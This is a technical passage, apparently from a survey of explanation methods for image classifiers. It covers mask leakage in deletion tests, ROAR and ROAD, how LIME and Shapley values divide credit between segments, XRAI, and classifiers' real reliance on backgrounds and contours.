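The size of the leak varied between classes. For sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive shapes, black or grey fill reduced accuracy much less than layer masking did. Obelisks are usually grey and sunglasses are often black, so the fill supplied a plausible surface as well as an outline. For T-shirts, ResNet-50 could even do better with the shirt completely covered than with the broken mask.

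Researchers often cover an object and treat the remaining accuracy as a measure of how much the classifier relies on the rest of the picture. For sunglasses and obelisks, this overestimates the reliance, because some of the remaining accuracy comes from the silhouette. For the same reason, occlusion underestimates the object's importance, as it did with the greyed-out bird.

The error can also go the other way. When Balasubramanian and Feizi covered prairie grouse in black, ResNet-50 often answered "black grouse", a related bird. It mistook covered bee-eaters for kites or vultures. In these cases, accuracy falls further than it would from losing the object alone, so the classifier seems to rely on the surroundings less than it does. An explanation of "prairie grouse" would overstate the importance of the bird's segment, because part of the drop comes from the fill adding evidence for another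 class.

Wide ResNet-50, AlexNet, SqueezeNet and DenseNet, all convolutional networks from the 2010s, showed similar patterns.

### Why training on grey patches did not cure it

Training on grey regions made ResNet-50 more robust to missing squares, but the network still used outlines. In the broken-mask test, the augmented network's average accuracy with black or grey fill matched or exceeded its accuracy with layer masking. But for sunglasses and megaliths, covering the object in black or grey reduced performance less than layer masking did, because the network was still using the outline.

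A likely reason is that the training patches had shapes and positions unrelated to the class. The network learned not to change its prediction because of a grey area, but training did not discourage it from recognising a grey area shaped like sunglasses, because such areas hardly ever occurred with a different label.

Balasubramanian and Feizi found the same limit in EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3, which were also trained on images with grey patches. Grey fill worked better than layer masking for these networks overall, but not for megaliths and hammerhead sharks. Pizzas and crates fill most of the picture, and their outlines reveal little about the class. The best removal method therefore depends on both the network and the class.

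### How much class information does a mask contain?

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) expressed the leak as an equation in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They were studying deletion tests, including a reversed version that removes the least relevant pixels first. In that version, a good explanation should hardly lower the accuracy.

They analyse a version called ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. It fills the removed pixels in every picture with a constant colour and trains a new classifier on the results. Retraining accustoms the classifier to the fill, but the classifier can also learn what the masks look like for each class.

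Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after removal and filling. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$. Rong and colleagues show that

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{evaluation outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}.$$

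- The **evaluation outcome** is everything the filled picture reveals about the class. It limits how accurate the retrained classifier can be.
- The **feature information** is what the remaining pixels add for someone who already knows the mask. The test is supposed to measure this quantity.
- The **mask information** is what the mask reveals on its own.
- The **mitigator** is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the filled picture. It is large if the picture hides the mask and zero if the picture shows it completely.

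The equation holds because the information that the picture and the mask provide together is the same whether one starts with the picture and adds what the mask contributes, or does the reverse.

The amount of information about the class, $I$ bits, only loosely determines how accurately the class can be predicted. For two equally common classes, the best possible accuracy lies between $(1+I)/2$ and an upper limit that also depends on $I$. With half a bit, it is between 75 and about 89 per cent.

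Rong and colleagues illustrate the leak with a task in which the class is the side of the picture that contains an object, left or right. If both sides are equally common, the class carries one bit of information. A good explanation marks the object, so the test removes it, and accuracy should fall to 50 per cent. But if the removed region is filled with black, the retrained classifier can identify the class from the side the black patch is on. The feature information is 0, the mask information is 1 and the mitigator is 0, so the outcome is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit. Accuracy stays at 100 per cent, so the test rates a perfect explanation as useless.

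If the fill were undetectable, the picture would show only background, and learning the mask would still provide the whole bit. The mitigator would then be 1 and the result would be $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, as it should be.

When the test removes the least relevant pixels first, a leak can make a worthless explanation look perfect. Rong and colleagues imagine an explanation that always ranks pixels at the top of the picture as least relevant for one class and pixels at the bottom as least relevant for the other. A retrained classifier can predict the class from the position of the gap, so its accuracy stays at the maximum even though the explanation has identified nothing relevant.

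A constant fill causes this problem because it marks the removed pixels. If the fill value does not otherwise occur in the picture, anyone can reconstruct the mask by listing the pixels with that value. The mask then adds no information beyond what is already in the picture, so the mitigator is zero. In practice, some original pixels may match the fill, but Rong and colleagues trained a network of only three convolutional layers to find the filled pixels, and it made almost no errors.

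One study measured how much the masks reveal about the class, using eight gradient-based explanation methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes. A ResNet-18 trained on the masks alone, without any pixel values, was almost 80 per cent accurate for one of the methods, compared with about 85 per cent with the complete pictures.

This figure does not apply directly to segmentation-based explanations. The masks selected individual pixels, which allows far more patterns than choosing among sixty segments, and the network was trained on them. A classifier that has never seen such masks can use only the outlines it recognises, such as the silhouette of an obelisk.

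Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues had already found an extreme case of a learned code in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). They studied explanation methods that train one network to select the important pixels and another to classify the picture from the selection. On handwritten digits, the second network classified 96 per cent of images correctly from a single pixel, because the first network recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues pointed out that ROAR could learn such a code as well. Their alternative, EVAL-X, trains the evaluating classifier on random masks, which carry no information about the class.

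Training on random masks does not rule out every code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructed explanations for film reviews that encoded the prediction and still passed the EVAL-X check. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) found that retrained models classified masked inputs better than expected, and attributed this to an encoding more complex than outlines.

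### Hiding the mask with ROAD

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by making the mask harder to reconstruct. They fill the removed region using noisy linear imputation, which treats each missing pixel as a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours have brightnesses of 100, 110, 120 and 130 and the diagonal ones are all 112, the missing pixel becomes $460/6 + 448/12 = 114$.

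When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so the method solves them together. It then adds a little random noise, since a network could otherwise learn to detect the exact linear relation. Because the fill continues the values around the gap, it also avoids an abrupt step at the mask edge. Rong and colleagues use this fill in ROAD (Remove and Debias), a removal test that does not involve retraining.

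They measured success by whether different versions of the test ranked the eight explanation methods alike. The table shows the rank correlations. Food-101 is a collection of larger photographs of dishes.

| Versions of the test compared | CIFAR-10, constant fill | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, constant fill | Food-101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
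| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-10, the new fill turned two unrelated rankings into fairly similar ones. It also made retraining largely unnecessary on both datasets, which cut the time to evaluate one explanation method on CIFAR-10 from 3,903 seconds with ROAR to 33 seconds with ROAD.

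Agreement between removal orders is less reliable. On Food-101 without retraining, which is how people use ROAD, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues explain that the methods' scores were so close that small differences could change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method may be better at finding relevant pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones.

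Their results with a third fill also make it doubtful that the leak was the only cause of the disagreement. This fill came from a generative network and was the hardest to detect, but when it was used on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two removal orders was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without it.

Whole segments are harder to hide than scattered pixels. Linear interpolation across a large gap produces a smooth patch whose outline can remain visible against a textured background.

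### What deletion and insertion tests reward

Deletion and insertion tests usually apply the original classifier without retraining, so silhouettes that it already recognises can affect the results. In a deletion test, a precise explanation can therefore be rated worse than a less precise one. Suppose one explanation marks exactly the sunglasses and another marks a rectangle over the eyes and nose. Filling the marked region with black leaves a sunglasses-shaped silhouette in the first case and a black rectangle in the second. The classifier's score for "sunglasses" may fall further with the rectangle, even though both fills remove the sunglasses completely.

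In the same test, an outline can improve an explanation's result, as with the prairie grouse. Removing the exact shape of the bird leaves a shape that looks like a black grouse, which lowers the score for "prairie grouse" more than the loss of the bird alone would. Part of the explanation's better result therefore comes from a mistake that its own outline caused.

Insertion tests start from an empty or blurred picture and restore the most important pixels first. An explanation with the right outline can score well even if the classifier makes little use of the restored content, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' example of an oval that suggests a balloon. Leakage can therefore help an explanation in an insertion test and count against the same explanation in a deletion test.

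The outline of a removed region matters particularly when researchers compare segmentation algorithms. Superpixels follow the contours of objects, unlike squares, so the two produce different silhouettes even if both explanations identify the same part of the picture. Segments that cover whole objects are the most likely to reveal the class. A better deletion score for one algorithm may reflect the classifier's response to the shape of its outlines, in addition to the effect of edge length.

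*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that tests which delete pixels, blur them or replace them with a mean colour often distinguish poorly between valid attribution maps and random ones. Leakage could contribute to this, but so could missingness bias.

### Restoring pixels, and ROAD in 2026

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) avoid artificial fill altogether in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They train a classifier to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a picture contains a faint pattern, such as a watermark. Each picture with the pattern has a twin without it. An explanation method scores each pixel by how much it contributes to the wrong answer, and the test replaces the highest-scoring pixels with those at the same positions in the twin. If the explanation has found the pattern,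 the classifier's score for the wrong answer falls and its score for the correct class recovers.

The replacement pixels belong to the same photograph, so they create little or no visible outline. Yang and colleagues argue that these pixels also carry no information about the wrong answer, which would make the leak negligible. They acknowledge that the altered pictures still differ slightly from normal ones.

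The benchmark tests whether a method can find a planted pattern in a specially trained classifier, but it cannot be used to check an explanation of an ordinary classifier's prediction. Yang and colleagues also excluded LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which they considered unreliable and slow, so their results do not cover the main segmentation-based methods.

ROAD is easier to apply because it works with existing classifiers, and several papers from 2026 use it. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested how well ROAD identifies good explanations. They placed simple shapes on crowded backgrounds that gave no clue to the class, so they knew which pixels mattered. They also tested deliberately meaningless explanations on ImageNet pictures. One gave all but two pixels the same importance. It scored well on Average Drop, a common measure that multiplies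 the picture by the attributions, but low on ROAD.

Domeniconi and colleagues also point out that ROAD depends only on the order of the attributions. Two segments with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 get the same result as two with 0.51 and 0.49, so ROAD cannot show whether an explanation divides the credit correctly.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, added ROAD to their evaluation because insertion and deletion tests can leak information through the mask's shape. They compared ten gradient-based explanation methods on ImageNet. With ResNet-18, the same two methods ranked first and second in both kinds of test, but SAMP ranked third by insertion score minus deletion score and eighth under ROAD. The tests differ in other ways too, so the leak may not explain all of SAMP's drop.

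Their figures also show that ROAD's two removal orders can still rank methods differently. SAMP ranked fourth of ten when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but tenth when the least relevant were removed first. Across all ten methods on ResNet-18, the published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.31 between the two orders. By contrast, *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) applied ROAD to nine methods on satellite images of burnt land, and both orders produced the same ranking. It describes ROAD as a way to reduce some removal artefacts without eliminating them all.

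These differences make it risky to report only one order. *H-Sets* (2026) removes only the most relevant pixels first, on the grounds that Rong and colleagues found the same results for both orders, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also describes the two as consistent. The two orders broadly agreed on CIFAR-10 but not on Food-101. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports both, so readers can see whether a method's advantage depends on the order of removal.

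## How do segment boundaries divide the credit between object and background?

An explanation method gives each segment a single score, so where the segment boundaries fall affects the attributions even if removing a segment leaves no visible edge or outline. Garreau and Mardaoui calculated the size of this effect for a simple detector, and the same reasoning applies to contours, where object and background meet.

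### A shape spread over several segments

The detector is the one from the bird example, which returns 1 only if a whole shape is bright. If $S$ is the set of pixels in the shape and $\tau$ is the brightness threshold, its output for a greyscale picture $x$ is

$$f(x) = \prod_{u \in S} \mathbf{1}[x_u > \tau].$$

Suppose the detector returns 1 for the original picture. Removing a segment can change this only if the segment contains part of the shape and its fill is no brighter than $\tau$. Let $p$ be the number of such segments. With black fill, these are all the segments that contain part of the shape. The theorem assumes enough copies for sampling noise to disappear, and it ignores LIME's small penalty on large coefficients. If the detector returns 0 for the original picture, all the coefficients are zero, provided that no segment has both a bright fill and dark shape pixels, because removing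 such a segment could make the detector return 1.

When the bandwidth $\nu$ is large, all copies have nearly equal weight, and a segment's coefficient is the difference between the average scores with and without it. A copy with segment $j$ scores 1 only if the coin flips also keep the other $p-1$, and a copy without it always scores 0. This gives the result already used for the wing tip:

$$\beta_j \approx \frac{1}{2^{p-1}} - 0 = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}.$$

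For a segment outside the shape, both averages are $1/2^p$ and the coefficient is zero. With sixty segments, LIME's default weights raise the coefficients for two, three or four segments by only about 0.01. Garreau and Mardaoui also ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 copies each time, and got coefficients close to the predicted ones.

Shapley values divide the credit equally, giving $1/p$ to each of the $p$ segments that touch the shape. If the segments return to a completely filled picture in random order, the score rises from 0 to 1 only when the last of these $p$ segments arrives, and each is equally likely to be last. The same result follows from three properties listed in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025): the values add up to the total change in the score, interchangeable segments get equal values, and a segment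 that never changes the score gets zero. One-at-a-time occlusion instead gives each of the $p$ segments the full score of 1, because removing any of them drops the score to 0.

| Segments touched | LIME: each (total) | Shapley: each (total) | Occlusion: each (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 2 | 0.5 (1) | 0.5 (1) | 1 (2) |
| 3 | 0.25 (0.75) | 0.33 (1) | 1 (3) |
| 4 | 0.125 (0.5) | 0.25 (1) | 1 (4) |

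LIME's total shrinks because its coefficients approximate Banzhaf values. Like Shapley values, these come from game theory, but they average a segment's contribution over all combinations of the other segments rather than over all orders, and they need not add up to the total. Covert and colleagues prove that a linear fit with equal weights produces exactly these values.

The shrinkage can distort comparisons between features. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if a model is the sum of two simpler models, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs. Suppose a bird classifier adds 0.3 to its score when it detects the head and 0.6 when it detects the whole body. The head fits into one segment, while the body covers four others. LIME gives the head 0.3 and each body segment $0.6 \times 0.125 = 0.075$, so the body gets 0.3 in total and seems no more important than the head. Shapley values give each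 body segment 0.15, which preserves the total of 0.6, but the head is still the highest-ranked segment. If the body were a single segment, it would rank above the head under both methods.

With finer segmentations, LIME may also miss the shape. A shape cut into ten segments stays intact in only one of 1,024 copies on average, so a standard run of 1,000 copies may not include one with the whole shape. This can leave the scores lopsided, which *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) identifies as a cause of poor explanations.

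### When the boundary lies on a contour

Suppose the classifier detects a contour by returning 1 if the brightness on its two sides differs by at least 100, on a scale from 0 to 255. A bird's wing has a brightness of 40, and the sky beside it has a brightness of 200. If the segment boundary follows the contour between them exactly, the two sides of the contour belong to different segments.

With a medium grey fill of 120, removing either segment reduces the difference to 80 and switches the detector off. This is the theorem's case of $p = 2$, so the sky and the wing each get 0.5. Half the credit goes to the background, although the classifier is detecting the bird's outline. That isn't a mistake in itself, because a contour is a difference between two sides and needs both.

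The credit is no longer divided equally when the fill replaces the contrast lost by removing a segment. With black fill, removing the wing leaves bright sky next to a black area, so the difference is 200 and the detector stays on. Removing the sky leaves a dark wing next to black, and the detector switches off. The score then depends only on the sky segment, which gets all the credit.

| Fill | Difference with only sky kept | Difference with only wing kept | Sky's coefficient | Wing's coefficient |
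|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (120) | 80 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Black (0) | 200 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| White (255) | 55 | 215 | 0 | 1 |
| Each segment's mean colour | 160 | 160 | 0 | 0 |

LIME's default mean colours leave the contour in place whichever segment LIME removes, so both segments get zero credit. Black fill has the opposite effect here to the one it had in the earlier model of mask edges, where it raised the wing's coefficient and lowered the sky's. The effect reverses because a new edge lowered the score in that model, but here it replaces the real contour and preserves the score. A real classifier may respond in both ways, so we can't tell from the fill colour alone which segment will gain credit.

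A small shift of the boundary can change the attributions as much as the choice of fill can. If the boundary lies a few pixels outside the wing's contour, the wing's segment contains both sides of the contour. With grey fill, the wing gets an attribution of 1 and the sky gets 0. If the boundary lies a few pixels inside the contour, the sky's segment contains both sides and gets 1. The sky's attribution can therefore be 0, 0.5 or 1 for the same picture and classifier.

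Contours usually run past several background segments, so the division of credit depends on how the classifier combines the parts of the contour. Suppose one segment covers the bird and five sky segments surround it. If the detector requires the complete outline, then $p = 6$ and each segment gets $1/32$ with grey fill, so the sky gets five sixths of the total credit. If the classifier instead averages five separate contour detectors, one for each sky segment, the bird takes part in all five and gets 0.5, while each sky segment gets 0.1. The sky's share is then one half.

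### Small features in straddling segments

A segment that straddles the object's boundary can merge a small decisive feature with its surroundings. In a hypothetical example, a classifier recognises a goldfinch by the red patch on its face. The patch has 60 pixels, but the segmentation algorithm joins it to 1,140 pixels of foliage. Removing this segment lowers the class score from 0.8 to 0.1, so occlusion gives the whole segment an attribution of 0.7.

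The display colours all 1,200 pixels of the segment evenly, and 95 per cent of them are foliage, so a viewer could easily overestimate how much the classifier relies on leaves. Dividing the attribution by the area understates the importance of the patch instead. The segment then averages about 0.0006 per pixel, while the patch on its own would average 0.0117, twenty times as much. A segment of 100 pixels with an attribution of just 0.06 would rank above the segment containing the patch. The same can happen to a small identification code in a scanned document if it shares a segment with blank paper.

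Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, measured how much the segmentation matters by setting a network's weights by hand so that it counted the pixels of certain colours and predicted the most common one. The pictures contained patches of these colours on a uniform background. Every pixel in a patch counted equally, so the correct attribution was known. They compared the explanations with it using the F1 score, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the explanation recovers, and is 1 for a perfect match.

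For the same classifier, LIME scored below 0.5 with segments from Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which merges similar neighbouring pixels. It scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with quickshift and above 0.6 with SAM, a 2023 network that outlines whole objects. Zhang and colleagues explain that LIME spreads each segment's score over all its pixels, so accurate attributions require accurate segments. But their design favours segments that cover whole objects, because every pixel of a patch was equally relevant. A segment covering a whole goldfinch would not have the same advantage if the classifier used only the bird's face.

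One remedy, used in *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021), is to score a set of segments, split the important ones and score their parts, then merge the results from several starting partitions. If each split produced four equal parts, two rounds would divide the 1,200-pixel goldfinch segment into parts of 75 pixels. A cut could also run through the red patch and divide its credit again, which is a good reason to use more than one partition.

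Requiring most of a segment to be important can make dilution worse. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) starts from pixel attributions and keeps a segment only if at least a fixed share of its pixels exceed a threshold. It uses the highest threshold at which the kept segments still produce the original prediction. If the required share were one half, the goldfinch segment would need 600 pixels above the threshold, but the patch supplies only 60. To keep the segment, the threshold would have to fall until 540 pixels of foliage also passed, and unimportant segments could then pass too.

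### Why large segments tend to score higher

For a linear classifier, a segment's LIME coefficient is the sum of its pixels' contributions. If the pixels contribute in the same direction, a larger segment gets a higher score. A sky segment with 2,000 pixels that each contribute 0.0001 gets 0.2, while an eye with 200 pixels that each contribute 0.0005 gets 0.1. A large segment is also more likely to contain a decisive feature by chance, and removing it changes more of the image.

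Merging segments has a similar effect when the classifier is nonlinear. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), Banzhaf values are the only measure it considers that gives a merged player the sum of the two original players' values. Since LIME approximates Banzhaf values, merging two segments with positive coefficients produces a segment with a higher coefficient than either had, provided that the fill stays the same. In the shape example with three segments, each gets 0.25, and merging two of them gives the new segment 0.5. The third segment also rises from 0.25 to 0.5, even though its boundary hasn't moved, because the shape now depends on two segments instead of three.

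The Shapley value of a merged segment generally doesn't equal the sum of its parts' values. If three segments each get one third of the credit and two of them are merged, the merged segment can get one half instead of two thirds, and the remaining sixth goes to the third segment. *groupShapley* (2021) shows that a Shapley value calculated for a whole group equals the sum of its members' values only under certain conditions. Merging pieces of an object can therefore shift credit to the background even when the total stays constant.

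If a segment's score is divided by its area, it measures the average contribution of each pixel instead of the contribution of the whole segment. In the linear example, the sky has the higher total but the eye has the higher average. The average is useful for finding compact evidence, but it makes the scores of small segments noisier. LIME's sampling error does not depend directly on a segment's area, so an error of 0.01 in every coefficient becomes 0.0005 per pixel for a segment of 20 pixels and 0.000005 for one of 2,000. Very small segments will then appear at both ends of the ranking by chance.

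LIME also ignores the area of segments when it weights altered copies of an image, since the weights depend only on the number of segments removed. A copy missing one segment out of sixty has a weight of 0.9994, whether that segment covers a thousandth of the picture or half of it. The *image segmentation* guide for visualime, a LIME package, cautions against the default distance measure when Felzenszwalb's algorithm produces segments of very different sizes.

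### XRAI: scoring regions without removing them

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) avoids random cut-outs by adding up gradient attributions within segments. It also divides each sum by area, combines several segmentations and widens every segment to include the edges around it.

1. **Segment the picture six times.** XRAI applies Felzenszwalb's algorithm with scale values of 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200. Higher values produce larger segments. It discards segments smaller than 20 pixels and pools the rest, so most pixels belong to several overlapping segments.
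2. **Widen the segments.** It extends each one by 5 pixels.
3. **Score the pixels.** It calculates integrated gradients twice, starting once from a black picture and once from a white one, and combines the results into an attribution $A_i$ for each pixel $i$.
4. **Select the regions.** Starting with an empty selection $M$, it repeatedly adds the segment $s$ with the highest gain, which in the published algorithm is

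$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i}{\text{area}(s \setminus M)}.$$

Here $s \setminus M$ is the part of the segment that XRAI has not yet selected. XRAI stops when the selection covers the whole picture or no segments remain, and it ranks segments in the order it selected them. Using six segmentations makes the result less dependent on any one scale. A small feature that shares a large segment with background at scale 1,200 may have its own segment at scale 50.

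Kapishnikov and colleagues widened the segments because segment boundaries usually follow image edges, and the attributions on the two sides of a thin edge are often related. Gradients are also large at edges in general. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the gradients for "cat" marked the edges of both animals. The dog's pixels affect the "cat" score because the class probabilities must sum to one.

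A difference filter shows why both sides of a contour should be in the same segment. At the wing's contour, the filter subtracts the wing's brightness from the sky's, giving 200 − 40 = 160. Starting from black, integrated gradients assigns 200 to the sky pixel and −40 to the wing pixel; starting from white, it assigns −55 and 215. If the segment boundary runs between the two pixels, the choice of starting picture decides which segment appears important. If a widened segment contains both, their sum is 160 with either starting picture. Averaging the black and white results also helps, giving 72.5 for the sky and 87.5 for the wing.

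However, the sky's widened segment contains the same two pixels, so widening does not determine which side of the contour should get the credit. Dividing by area usually gives it to the smaller segment. Once XRAI has selected that segment, the formula excludes its pixels from the other segment's gain, so the first segment keeps the credit for the whole edge.

Small segments also change far more than large ones when XRAI widens them. A rectangle of 4 by 5 pixels, the minimum area, grows to as much as 14 by 15, or 210 pixels. More than 90 per cent of those pixels come from neighbouring segments, so the score of such a small segment depends mainly on its surroundings. A square of 100 by 100 pixels grows by only about 21 per cent.

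Kapishnikov and colleagues used a second version of the gain for their reported results. It averages the attribution over the whole selection, including the candidate segment, instead of over the new pixels alone. This version can favour small segments even if they contribute nothing. Suppose the selection has 2,500 pixels and a total attribution of 0.8. Adding an empty segment of 100 pixels lowers the average to 0.00031 per pixel, while adding 1,000 pixels with a total of 0.1 lowers it to 0.00026. The empty segment would therefore be added first under the second version, but the segment with evidence would be added first under the printed formula. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the printed formula can produce better results.

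They tested the method by starting with a blurred picture and sharpening the highest-ranked regions first. They plotted the classifier's performance against the amount of detail in the picture, which they estimated from its compressed file size. The table shows the areas under these curves for two convolutional networks, with performance measured by either accuracy or the probability of the original class. Grad-CAM, the main competitor, builds a coarse attribution map from the network's late layers.

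| Method | ResNet-50: probability | ResNet-50: accuracy | Inception: probability | Inception: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Plain gradients | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
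| Edges of the picture | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random ranking | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

Grouping pixels into regions clearly improved on the integrated gradients that XRAI started from, but XRAI and Grad-CAM performed about equally well. An edge map is computed without the classifier, yet on ResNet-50 it achieved higher accuracy than plain gradients or integrated gradients with a black baseline. Sharpening edges restores much of the information a classifier needs, so a method can do fairly well in this test just by marking edges. Sharp regions on a blurred background can also reveal an object's outline.

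XRAI had a larger lead when Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the attributions with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.836, against 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.729 for integrated gradients with black and white baselines. The area is 1 when every object pixel scores higher than every background pixel. A comparison with outlines favours segments that follow object contours, whether or not the classifier uses the whole object.

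### Later evidence on widening and averaging

Kapishnikov and colleagues did not compare XRAI with and without widening, so we can't tell from their results how much this step contributed. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) reports a related experiment on models that outline an object after receiving a few labelled examples. The attributions changed abruptly at the boundary of the object's mask, and pixels just outside the mask received negative scores that the paper regards as errors. Smoothing the mask softened the transition but worsened the loss score from 12.01 to 13.90. Widening the mask by 15 pixels before smoothing brought the score to 11.56, slightly better than the original. The paper calls these differences small and justifies the choice of mask mainly by how the maps look. Since the experiment used known object masks and a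 different type of model, it offers only weak support for widening in XRAI.

Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, tested XRAI's averaging over regions by applying it to eight sets of pixel scores, one of them random. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise whether a chest scan showed a contrast agent, a substance that makes blood vessels more visible. A clinical expert helped them mark the relevant anatomy in 290 scans. They used the Dice coefficient to measure the overlap between these areas and XRAI's highest-ranked regions. The coefficient is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas that don't overlap.

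Integrated gradients with black and white baselines, XRAI's usual choice, reached a maximum of 0.51. Ignoring the signs of the pixel scores before averaging raised this to 0.64, and raised the result for a black baseline alone from 0.36 to 0.63. Random scores reached 0.09. Brocki and colleagues suggest that positive and negative scores can cancel out within a region, losing information. Kapishnikov and colleagues had considered such cancellation an advantage because it removes areas with strong but contradictory pixel scores, such as the edges of irrelevant objects.

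Cancellation cannot explain the whole improvement, because ignoring the signs also helped when Brocki and colleagues compared individual pixels with the marked anatomy, without any averaging. For integrated gradients with a black baseline, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.53 to 0.91. Both comparisons also measure agreement with an expert, who may use different parts of the scan from the classifier. XRAI's segments come from the scan and may not match the groups of high scores in the attribution map. Brocki and colleagues propose segmenting the attribution map itself, or replacing the average with another statistic.

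## How can an artefact be told from evidence the classifier really uses?

Experiments that do not depend on attributions have found that classifiers use evidence near contours, in the background and at the frame of a picture, so a high score in one of these places is not by itself a sign of an artefact. A test for artefacts therefore has to separate them from evidence the classifier uses, even though both can lie on the same pixels.

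### Real reliance on backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much networks rely on backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They then cut out the objects and pasted each one onto a background from a picture of either the same class or a random class. Pasting leaves similar seams in both cases, so a difference in accuracy should come from what the background contains.

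The table gives the percentage accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks. In the "background only" pictures, repeated pieces of background cover the rectangle around the object. Guessing would give 11 per cent.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
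| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |

The gap between the last two rows is 6.0 points for the ImageNet network and 14.3 points for the other network. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, they found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class, but this worst-case figure is weak evidence about typical pictures.

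The comparison with the original pictures is less reliable. The ImageNet network lost 13.9 points when the new background came from the same class. Some of this loss may be real, because a pasted object no longer matches its surroundings in scale and light, but seams and cutting errors probably contributed. Comparing the original pictures directly with the random backgrounds gives a loss of 19.9 points, more than three times the 6.0 points attributed to the background's class in the matched comparison.

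Newer models still use backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on captions. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures and filled the gaps with inpainting, which generates content to match the surroundings. Six representative models still named the missing object's class in 13.3 per cent of cases on average, compared with 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

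Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects onto backgrounds that varied in how related they were to the object. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points, depending on the model, from the most to the least related backgrounds. The decline persisted in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures after they controlled for the visible seam around the pasted object, so seams do not explain it. Nature scenes were mainly responsible for the decline. With some backgrounds, more often scenes of human surroundings, accuracy rose as the background became less related.

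### Real reliance on contours

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one kind of visual information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt local shape, they cut pictures into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 28 per cent, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe 62 per cent, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, 65 per cent. Human participants kept 76 per cent. Smoothing away texture did much less damage to the basic ResNet-50, which kept 80 per cent.

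Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, but shuffling also creates edges. Cutting a picture 224 pixels wide into a 6 by 6 grid produces ten straight cuts totalling 2,240 pixels, against 896 pixels for a 3 by 3 grid. With the coarser grid, the basic ResNet-50 retained 83 per cent of its accuracy. The seams may therefore have caused part of its sharp drop under the finer grid, especially as Blücher and colleagues found that a modern training recipe makes ResNet-50 less sensitive to covered segments. The modern networks still lost more than a third of their accuracy, so they plausibly rely on contours and small shapes too, but how much is uncertain.

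### Importance at the frame of the picture

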